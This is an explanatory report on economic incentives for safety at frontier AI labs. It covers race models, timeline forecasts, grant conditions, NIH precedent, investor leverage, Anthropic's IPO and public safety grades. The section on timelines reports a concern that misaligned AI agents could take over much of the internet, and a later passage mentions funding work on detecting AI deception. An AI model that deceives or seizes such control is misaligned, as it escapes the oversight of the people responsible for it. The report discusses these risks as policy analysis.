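Two SAFE teams share a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, so each gets 50 a round. An UNSAFE team facing a SAFE one takes the whole prize in 67 rounds, or about 150 a round, but a 50% risk of disaster halves the expected amount to 75. Although a team does better by being UNSAFE against either kind of rival, two UNSAFE teams get only 37.5 a round each. In the simulations, the population was entirely UNSAFE 81% of the time even when the risk of disaster was 75%, and almost never when it was 90%.

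Conditional teams make no difference when the prize is near. They play SAFE only once against an UNSAFE rival, but they lose the race because of that one slow round. More teams make it harder for safety to spread, because a single UNSAFE team can beat all the careful ones. With N teams, the second threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams and the same speed advantage, safety spreads only if the risk exceeds 94%.

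A distant prize hardly affects what teams earn in a round. With W = 1,000,000, the prize is worth 0.01 a round, while the shared income is 4 and precautions cost 1. If nobody monitors the teams, always playing SAFE displaces UNSAFE only when p is above 64%, but the conditional strategy does so when p is above 25%. The conditional strategy loses a little in the first round, matches the rival from then on, and earns the full benefit of mutual safety whenever it meets another careful team.

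Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is enough to keep a long race safe, and their simulations mostly support this. In two versions of the distant race at p = 75%, with different chances of detecting unsafe work, the population was entirely UNSAFE 13% and 20% of the time, compared with 81% in the near race. UNSAFE play persists partly because payoffs per round are small in the distant race, so a team has little tendency to copy a more successful rival. At the paper's setting, a team that compares itself with a rival earning one unit more copies it only 50.25% of the time.

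Han and colleagues judge what is best for everyone by the teams' earnings alone, and they assume a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. They warn against over-regulation when p is below 33%, because the teams then earn more by skipping precautions. That conclusion would not hold for a catastrophic risk.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, with each team competing only with the teams it is linked to. When every team had the same number of rivals, the results barely changed. When a few teams had many links and most had few, UNSAFE play became rarer in both short and long races. This suggests that regulators could achieve much of their effect by focusing on a few well-connected companies. But each team in these simulations takes part in many separate two-team races, unlike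 in a single contest among all the frontier labs for one prize.

In an article for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) argue that regulation is most needed in the races that will end soonest. In practice, competitors respond to how long they think they have. The 2019 paper warns that advertising AGI as imminent could itself speed up the race and reduce precautions. In the repeated game, too, a lab that hears the race may end next year puts less weight on later years.

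### When racing and restraint are both stable

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can make development safer by waiting, unlike the teams in Han and colleagues' model. A firm's capability grows by one unit a year at full speed, and the safe level of capability rises by g units a year whatever the firms do, where g is between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh call keeping capability at the safe level as it rises "pacing".

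A firm's profit is exp(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's. A firm's progress therefore raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make a race from the safe line as costly as the actual, changing danger makes it.

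| Effective hazard | What can be stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get from racing together. If they lose less than that to the danger, both prefer the race and no agreement to slow down will last. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It loses its own growth while its rival keeps advancing, so it will slow down only if the danger is greater. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which they can get stuck in a race neither wants.

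One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. If its unit of time is ten years, full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20% a year, and the cutoffs are disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. A constant hazard of 4% a year is then too low to stop the race. Faster safety progress changes this:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Cutoffs (a year) | What can be stable at a 4% hazard |
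|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% and 10% | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 3% and 6% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 1% and 2% | Pacing only |

When safety progresses quickly, a firm that keeps to the safe line gives up little growth, which is an argument for subsidising safety research that every firm can use. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, in which labs that did more safety work also raced harder. But the argument doesn't hold in the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where danger grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety.

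A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does greater patience, though patience matters less than in the repeated game above. If the hazard is the same at every level above the safe line, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate. Patience favours pacing when the hazard grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous years at the end.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm can't bring that about just by slowing down. In one example, a leader with a small head start considers slowing until its rival catches up, when the rival will race regardless. For each unit of the leader's starting profit, slowing is worth 0.3396 and racing on is worth 0.3448, so the leader keeps racing to avoid a loss of about 1.5%. A small payment to a firm that slows first would cover that loss, but a lasting change also requires the rival to expect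 restraint. Below the lower cutoff, changing expectations doesn't help, and an incentive has to change the payoffs for as long as the race lasts.

The cutoffs also depend on how fast capability raises profit. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in a year, which suggests that the cutoffs are now high and that firms guided only by profit would not hold back unless they saw a very large danger.

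### Hidden progress and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can't see each other's models until release. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts, so pacing can last only if the delay between development and release is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant hazard of 6%, their formula gives a maximum delay of about ten and a half months. At a hazard of 9%, the maximum is about six years. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any delay. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

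In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make stopping permanent and suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, however great the danger. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever.

Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate. A firm that will learn quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation instead of stopping first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Decades of competition could give firms time to build trust, but the model doesn't include that possibility, because a firm in it learns about its rival only by seeing whether the rival stops.

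### Are decades available?

All of this matters less if the race will be over in two years, as some well-informed people expect. On 10 November 2026, six forecasters writing for the AI Futures Project all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

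Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their earlier model. Simple extrapolations of several trends then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

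Several of these extrapolations start from the same estimate or from Anthropic's own reports, so they are not independent. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the case for 2027 is much weaker at the bottom of that range. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their work might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

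The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) found little reason to change the group's dates, and the large revision came less than three months later. The group's earlier forecasts had been too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's published scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%.

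Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar picture in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet. He also thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. Amodei sees data that outsiders don't, but he runs a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

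Others doubt that rapid progress in the labs will change society equally fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and regulators and hospitals have to change how they work before patients benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

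Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence that AI will soon automate research. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the researchers see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This is early evidence from a few attempts, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

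The two groups are partly addressing different questions. Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do inside a lab, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly discuss how soon that will change the world outside it. A lab could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still spend twenty years selling its products to hospitals, banks and governments.

How easily safety can be rewarded depends mainly on whether an early lead in automated research becomes permanent. If it does, the prize is near and enormous, and the threat of retaliation in 2035 will deter nobody. A lab that expects a 50% chance each year of the race ending this way has a δ of 0.475 in the repeated game, so it would race even for a dash worth 5. If rivals can catch up and most of the money comes from decades of ordinary sales, the race is closer to Han and colleagues' distant case, and reciprocity has a chance of working.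 Nobody knows which is right, so it is risky to rely on incentives that need years to take effect.

Governments could also make the race longer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from labs and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A credible delay would also strengthen the other incentives that depend on a long future. But those incentives can't bring about the delay, because they are still weak when the labs have to agree to it.

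### What a long race demands of an incentive

An incentive that will probably disappear in a few years is weak today. In the repeated game with δ at 0.855, suppose there is also a 20% chance each year that restraint collapses for some outside reason, such as a new government or a change of chief executive. After a collapse, both labs go back to racing regardless of how they behaved before. This risk lowers the largest dash that restraint can withstand from 14.8 to 7.3, even in years when everyone is keeping to the arrangement. A useful test for any lever is therefore how likely the labs think it is to still be there when they expect to benefit from it.

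Changes of government are the most predictable threat to rewards for safety. The United States will hold three more presidential elections before 2040. A tax credit or a rule that one president creates by order can disappear under the next, and a lab that expects this has little reason to reorganise its research around the credit or rule. Legislation is usually harder to reverse, and a programme with its own funding and staff may be harder still.

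Company promises depend on who runs the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's latest safety measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, a later chief executive can drop them more easily than commitments required by contract or law. Even a chief executive who stays may face investors with different priorities, or a rival that has just taken the lead.

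New technology can make an incentive ineffective while it is still in force. Suppose a government pays labs for passing a particular test of whether a model can help build a weapon. In ten years the main danger may come from groups of AI agents working together, and the government would be paying for the wrong protection. A rule that regulators can revise avoids this, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby every year. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the reward should track the gap between capability and safety, but there is no agreed way to measure that gap.

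Labs have the weakest incentive to fund the research that takes longest to produce benefits. Suppose a research programme would bring a lab $100 million of benefit in fifteen years. With δ at 0.855, the lab values it today at less than $10 million, mostly because the race may be over before the benefit arrives. A funder with the same 5% discount rate, who would gain the $100 million whether or not the race had ended, values it at $46 million. If the programme costs $30 million, the lab won't pay for it, but the funder has good reason to. However, the funder must choose what to pay for now, fifteen years before anyone can check whether the work was useful.

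## What can funders and investors require?

A funder can withhold money until researchers have a good enough plan for dealing with the risks of their work. It can check that plan today, even though nobody can yet check whether a fifteen-year research programme will prove useful.

### How a condition on a grant works

The simplest condition funders can set is a written statement. Britain's £1.5 billion Global Challenges Research Fund, one of the examples in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*, gave applicants 3,500 characters to explain how their project would help to reduce gender inequality. A statement about risks is harder to get right, because applicants competing for money have little reason to advertise their project's dangers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to list risks when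 they applied for a grant. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some applicants may not see the risks, since researchers generally do badly at spotting ethical issues in their own work, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*.

In 2020 Stanford University added outside reviewers and a penalty. Its Ethics and Society Review covers grants from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

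1. Applicants describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also state what principles researchers in their field should follow and how their own design applies them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund and passes them to the review panel.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers see only the written comments.
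4. If the panel is worried, the researchers have to reply, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel recommends releasing the money or, as a last resort, refusing it. The institute keeps the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to reply, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised risks that the applicants had missed. The panel advises researchers more than it screens them, and the threat of refusal mainly ensures that they take part.

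Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the small projects and got answers from 23. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the second figure. The interviews suggest that many of the changes were small. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made, and two of those four described major changes. One engineer was considering making privacy the central question of a project on well-being in buildings. Another researcher might have changed the project but had already collected the data.

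This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers were reporting on themselves, nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. There was also no comparison group of projects without the review.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). In one case, researchers building a program to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pushed them for stronger safeguards, and they consulted government and industry and found the existing guidance inadequate. But most of the risks the panel finds are closer to ordinary accidents than to catastrophes. The most common were bias, in 80% of projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%.

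Public funders could do the same on a larger scale. In *Research ethics*, part of a 2022 law, the U.S. Congress took the view that considering safety when reviewing federal grants may help prevent harm. In 2024 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, asked for advice on how to do this. Until then, it had scored applicants on the benefits of their work to society. Stanford's reviewers suggested adding one or two specialists to the existing panels, since a separate review would take more time and money.

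### A condition that covered whole institutions

For fifty years, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has attached safety conditions to research on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. When biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, some feared it could make a harmless bacterium cause an epidemic. Researchers paused some experiments and, at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on principles for containing the rest. NIH turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

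The first version of the guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Other federal agencies then imposed the same rules on the work they funded, so a scientist could not avoid the rules by applying to a different agency. NIH now requires any institution that takes its money for recombinant DNA research to apply the guidelines to all such research, "irrespective of the source of funding" (NIH, 2024). If a privately funded project breaks the rules, the institution can lose its NIH money for every recombinant DNA project it runs.

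Suppose a professor has a $1 million contract from a company, at a university that gets $100 million a year from NIH for this kind of research. Even if the professor would risk the $1 million, the university won't risk the $100 million, so it has a strong reason to police its staff, which it does through a local biosafety committee.

The condition does not bind a company that takes no NIH money for this research, and NIH can only invite it to comply. Fredrickson, who was director of NIH in 1977, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that a federal committee decided that year that covering every laboratory would require a new law. Congress considered a dozen bills and passed none.

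Sources disagree about why private laboratories followed the NIH rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to compel them. Johnson, writing for Congress in 1982, reports that most companies complied voluntarily. Fredrickson's account fits Johnson's better, since it describes using those powers only as a helpful way to explore an alternative to a law. Several cities were also holding hearings on the research, and companies may have preferred the NIH rules to the local limits or bans that campaigners wanted.

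The guidelines needed revision within six months but contained no procedure for it until the 1979 version. Fredrickson writes that they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced. By 1981 NIH had exempted work with the laboratory strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used. Two prominent scientists proposed making the whole system voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep it mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

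No experiment with recombinant DNA is known to have started an epidemic. That doesn't prove the condition worked, because by 1982 many scientists thought the original fears had been exaggerated. The history does show that a grant condition can last for decades and loosen as evidence comes in. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency shouldn't regulate research it funds, because it has a conflict of interest. An AI lab that pays outsiders to study the safety of its own models has a similar conflict.

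### What gives a funder leverage

A calculation shows why NIH could impose costly rules on a university but a charity would struggle to impose them on a frontier lab. Suppose complying costs the recipient C, and losing the funder would cost it V after it had replaced as much of the money as it could. If q is the chance that the funder discovers a breach and acts on it, a recipient that cares only about money complies when q × V is greater than C.

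The lab in the first example lost $1.3 billion by testing its model for three months. These invented cases show what kind of funder could make it run the tests:

| Money supplied | Share lost if the lab has to replace it | Chance of catching a breach | Expected loss from refusing to test | Does the lab test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100% | 100% | $0.05 billion | No |
| $10 billion | 10% | 100% | $1 billion | No |
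| $10 billion | 20% | 100% | $2 billion | Yes |
| $10 billion | 20% | 50% | $1 billion | No |

A funder therefore needs to supply a lot of money, be hard to replace, and be able to tell whether the recipient has complied. Stanford's panel does well on the first two counts, because academics are often short of funds and the initial statement for a small grant is only about a page long. But although researchers report on their commitments once a year, the panel would find it hard to know if a team had quietly dropped one.

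Funders can increase V by acting together. If a lab can replace one investor easily but not ten, a condition that all ten insist on is much harder to refuse. The federal agencies achieved something like this when they adopted the NIH guidelines. Joint action doesn't work if a large funder stays out, since the lab can get its money from that funder instead.

### Conditions on publication

Academic conferences have different leverage, because researchers need publications to build a career. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. The following year it replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

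Bernstein and colleagues point out that conferences enforce such a condition only at the end of a project, after researchers have chosen their data, models and methods. Authors can still describe the risks more honestly or hold back a dangerous detail, but they have little reason to start again. The requirement did get some people to think about ethics. One researcher interviewed at Stanford said it was their only previous experience of a structured ethics review.

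Conferences have almost no influence over a frontier lab's main products. A company can sell a model without publishing a paper about it, and may prefer to keep its methods secret. If a conference imposed burdensome conditions, some companies would probably publish less, and outsiders would know less about their models.

### Money reserved for safety

A funder can also pay for safety work directly, without placing conditions on capability work. In 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. The same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project also offered free cloud computing, which many academics need as much as money.

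These sums pay for much more in a university than in a frontier lab. The projects that Stanford's panel reviewed cost an average of about $420,000, so $50 million would pay for around 120 of them. Anthropic's commitments for computing and leases exceed $100 billion a year, and $50 million covers less than four and a half hours of that. A programme of this size can support a field of independent researchers but can't pay for a lab to delay a release.

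A safety grant to a lab may not increase the total amount of safety work. Suppose a lab plans to spend $200 million on safety and then receives a $50 million safety grant. It can cut its own contribution to $150 million and spend the difference on capability work, while truthfully reporting that the whole grant went to safety. The funder can guard against this by paying only for safety spending above last year's level, or by supporting projects the lab wouldn't otherwise do. Both require access to the lab's accounts and some agreement about what counts as safety work. Funding an outside group avoids most of the problem, though the lab may still cut its own safety spending if it expects others to do the research.

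In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent scientists called in *Science* for large AI companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Unlike a fixed sum, a share grows with the company. But it doesn't slow the race by itself, since labs may give up some of the added safety to move faster, as they do in Gan's model.

Promises to reserve a share of resources for safety are also hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing. Although the promise was public, no outsider had a contract to enforce it or a way to measure how much computing the team received.

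Access to computing could be a better basis for conditions than cash. A provider can cut off access at any time, whereas a grant-maker loses its leverage once it has paid. The provider can also measure how much computing a customer uses, though it can't easily tell what for. A public computing centre could therefore offer free computing time to academics and small companies that agree to safety tests. This would be harder with the largest labs, which buy most of their computing from businesses that want to sell as much as they can.

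### Do longer grants change what people study?

Researchers often avoid slow projects because their funding may run out before they finish. Suppose a researcher relies on two-year grants, each with a 60% chance of renewal. A six-year project needs two renewals, so it has only a 36% chance of being finished. If an unfinished project is worth nothing, the six-year project has to be almost three times as valuable as a two-year one to be equally attractive. Funders can remove this disadvantage by offering six-year grants.

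Evidence from medical research suggests that the terms of funding matter. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared American life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure and gives its scientists a lot of freedom, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and results specified in advance. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored newer topics. Part of the difference may come from talent that the economists could not measure, because the institute chooses people it believes in.

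A secure post gives researchers freedom but no particular reason to use it for safety. Someone with ten years of funding for machine learning may spend those years making models more capable, especially if colleagues admire that work and companies pay for it. To get more safety research, the funder has to choose the field as well as the length of the grant. The funder then again faces the difficulty of deciding now which problems will matter in ten years. One compromise is to commit to a researcher and a broad problem, such as detecting deception by AI systems, and let the researcher change the method as models change.

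### What investors can ask for

An investor who buys shares from a private company can negotiate terms such as a board seat, regular reports, a veto over some decisions, or payment in stages. Any of these could be used to promote safety. For example, the investor could make half the money depend on an outside audit of how the company tests its models.

An investor who insists on a safety condition may lose the deal. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and six months later it sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. An investor who turned down the May round over a safety condition would have missed most of that rise.

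A single buyer had little leverage in the November offering. Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Because demand was strong, it priced 980 million at $83 instead, for the widely reported total of $81 billion. The banks then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Of that, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. A $50 million grant programme would equal about 0.05% of the total.

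Reported valuations differ mainly because the share price moved. The $1.5 trillion figure is based on the offering price and includes stock options and similar rights. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Seven companies that make chips, sell computing or do both also bought $26 billion of shares privately at the offering price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Anthropic could replace their money far more easily than their products, so together they may have more leverage than any other group of shareholders. But they earn more when labs buy more computing, and Google is also a direct competitor. They have little commercial reason to ask Anthropic to slow down.

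The investors with the best financial reason to want safety are those who own a little of everything. In the first example, three months of testing cost the lab $1.3 billion. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of the lab, 1% of its rivals and 1% of many other companies, and that a quarter of the damage from a disaster would fall on those other companies:

| Effect of the tests on the pension fund | $ million |
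|---|---|
| Loss on its shares in the lab | −13 |
| Gain on its shares in the rivals, which are more likely to win the prize | +10 |
| Smaller expected loss from disaster on its other shares | +10 |
| Total | +7 |

The fund gains from the tests even though the lab loses. A fund that owned only the lab would vote against them. But a 1% shareholder can't order the tests, and it would bear the full cost of campaigning for them while the other shareholders shared the benefit. If several such funds pressed all the labs to slow down together, they could also face problems under competition law.

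Anthropic's offering may matter more for safety through the people it made rich. Its seven co-founders say they plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Inquisitr reports that this fund, staff pledges and company matching gifts could provide $156 billion for charity. Spending 1% of that on safety research each year would be about $1.6 billion, more than thirty times a $50 million programme.

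However, until the donors sell their shares, the value of this money depends on Anthropic's success. A 10% fall in the share price would cut the founders' pledge by about $11 billion. A charity funded this way may hesitate to support research that could embarrass the company or lead to a costly delay. Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling early or by letting people with no stake in any lab choose the grants.

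### Who controls the company

Company law can protect directors who put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic describes its mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors could therefore approve the $1.3 billion tests and defend the decision in court.

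Anthropic's directors could also decide not to test. The company was founded under Delaware law, which gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance. Only shareholders can sue them for getting it wrong, not the members of the public who bear the risk. Shareholders who sue a private company's directors must own at least 2% of its shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. At the offering price, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so the listing has greatly increased the number of people who could bring a case. They would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had exceeded their discretion.

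A stronger arrangement gives control to people with no financial stake in the company, as in the Long-Term Benefit Trust that Anthropic described in 2023. Its trustees would in time choose most of the company's board. Investors can't outbid the trustees for this power, and the trustees can replace directors who neglect safety. But under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

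OpenAI's experience shows that legal control may not be enough. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company depended on its employees and on Microsoft, which could hire them. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the board of the new public benefit corporation. That right will be most useful if the foundation has enough information to notice a problem early and can find new leaders whom the staff will accept.

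An American company that sells shares to the public also has to describe the important risks in its prospectus and update investors afterwards, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. This gives lawyers and accountants a reason to ask how the company tests its models, and it makes false claims about safety more expensive.

But the duty covers what matters to investors, who can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose the lab in the first example announced that its untested model had a 0.5% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected damage would be $10 billion. If the lab were worth $100 billion, its shareholders' expected loss would be $0.5 billion, so the share price should fall by only about 0.5%, even if they fully believed the announcement.

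## Do customers, staff and the public reward safer labs?

Besides investors, a company depends on customers and staff, who can go elsewhere. Anthropic's strategy, which it calls a "race to the top", assumes that these people will favour a careful lab. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who says the aim is to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially".

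The argument is that a careful lab attracts customers, who want a model they can trust, and good researchers, who want an employer they respect. Rivals then copy its precautions to win these people back, and the careful lab has to improve again to stay ahead. If this works, the lab in the first example could recover its missing $1.3 billion from customers who value the tests. Or its rivals might start testing for three months too, so that testing no longer puts it behind.

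In October 2026, Dario Amodei repeated the argument that building AI responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for others. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, who had asked why anyone should trust Anthropic. Calvin was unhappy that the company had secretly circulated draft legislation to lawmakers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

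Critics reply that pressure to improve doesn't stop the least careful competitor. Anthropic published its safety framework, a set of rules for handling models that may be dangerous, in September 2023. Meta published one 17 months later, a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

Suppose three labs each have a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. If competition on safety leads two of them to cut their risk to 0.1%, the total annual risk falls by more than half, from about 1.5% to 0.7%, but the third lab now accounts for more than two-thirds of what remains. People who switch to a more careful lab are still exposed to the third lab's risk.

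### When competition makes products safer

Tsoy's model, published in October 2026, shows how customers can reward safety without knowing anything about it. In the earlier example, travel agencies rent a chatbot from a single AI provider, and they lose money when it gives bad advice. The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its chatbot on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee.
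3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

An agency's effective amount of safety data is k + n^ρ, where k is its own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the provider's general data is for the agency's particular task. If the provider's data falls short of a certain level, each agency adds enough to reach it. That level is

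(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where b is again the extra cost of imperfect training, β the speed at which data reduces it, and λ the price of data. A is the amount by which an agency's profit rises when its cost per sale falls by one unit.

Competition can raise or lower an agency's safety spending. An agency gains from sales it takes from rivals, although they add little to the industry's total profit, and this pushes its safety spending above the level that would be best for the agencies jointly. But Tsoy also finds that more competitors can reduce safety, because competition lowers profits and an agency with fewer sales gains less from avoiding accidents.

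These figures come from putting β = 1 into Tsoy's formulas and assuming that the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1):

| Competing agencies | Safety data, compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Safety data, compared with two agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% more | the same |
| 5 | 53% more | 17% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 33% less |

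The provider has a weaker incentive because its fees recover only part of the benefit of its training. If it charges a flat subscription, has the same bargaining power as each agency and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. As long as they are adding data of their own, they make up the shortfall and safety doesn't suffer, but they pay many times over for data the provider could have bought once. If the agencies add no data, the provider alone determines how safe the chatbot is.

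A fine for accidents raises b, which makes safety data more valuable. With β = 1, the amount of data grows with the square root of b, so fines would have to quadruple the cost of accidents to halve their number. Fines also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies avoid both problems but cost public money, and they have to go to the right company. When the agencies are adding data, a small subsidy to the provider mostly saves the agencies money, while a subsidy for the agencies' data makes the chatbots safer. If the agencies add nothing, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

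The model supports a race to the top among travel agencies more than among frontier labs. It has only one AI provider, so no rival lab can copy that provider's precautions, and it excludes catastrophic risk. An agency will pay for a chatbot that gets cancellation terms right, but it gains nothing from a test of whether the AI behind it could help someone build a weapon.

### Public grades for AI companies

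Outside experts could help customers and the public compare labs on dangers that customers never experience. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has published safety grades for AI companies since late 2024. It intends the grades to create "reputational pressure", according to the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts in AI and its governance reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The overall score is the average of their assessments, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

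| Company | Score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D | F |
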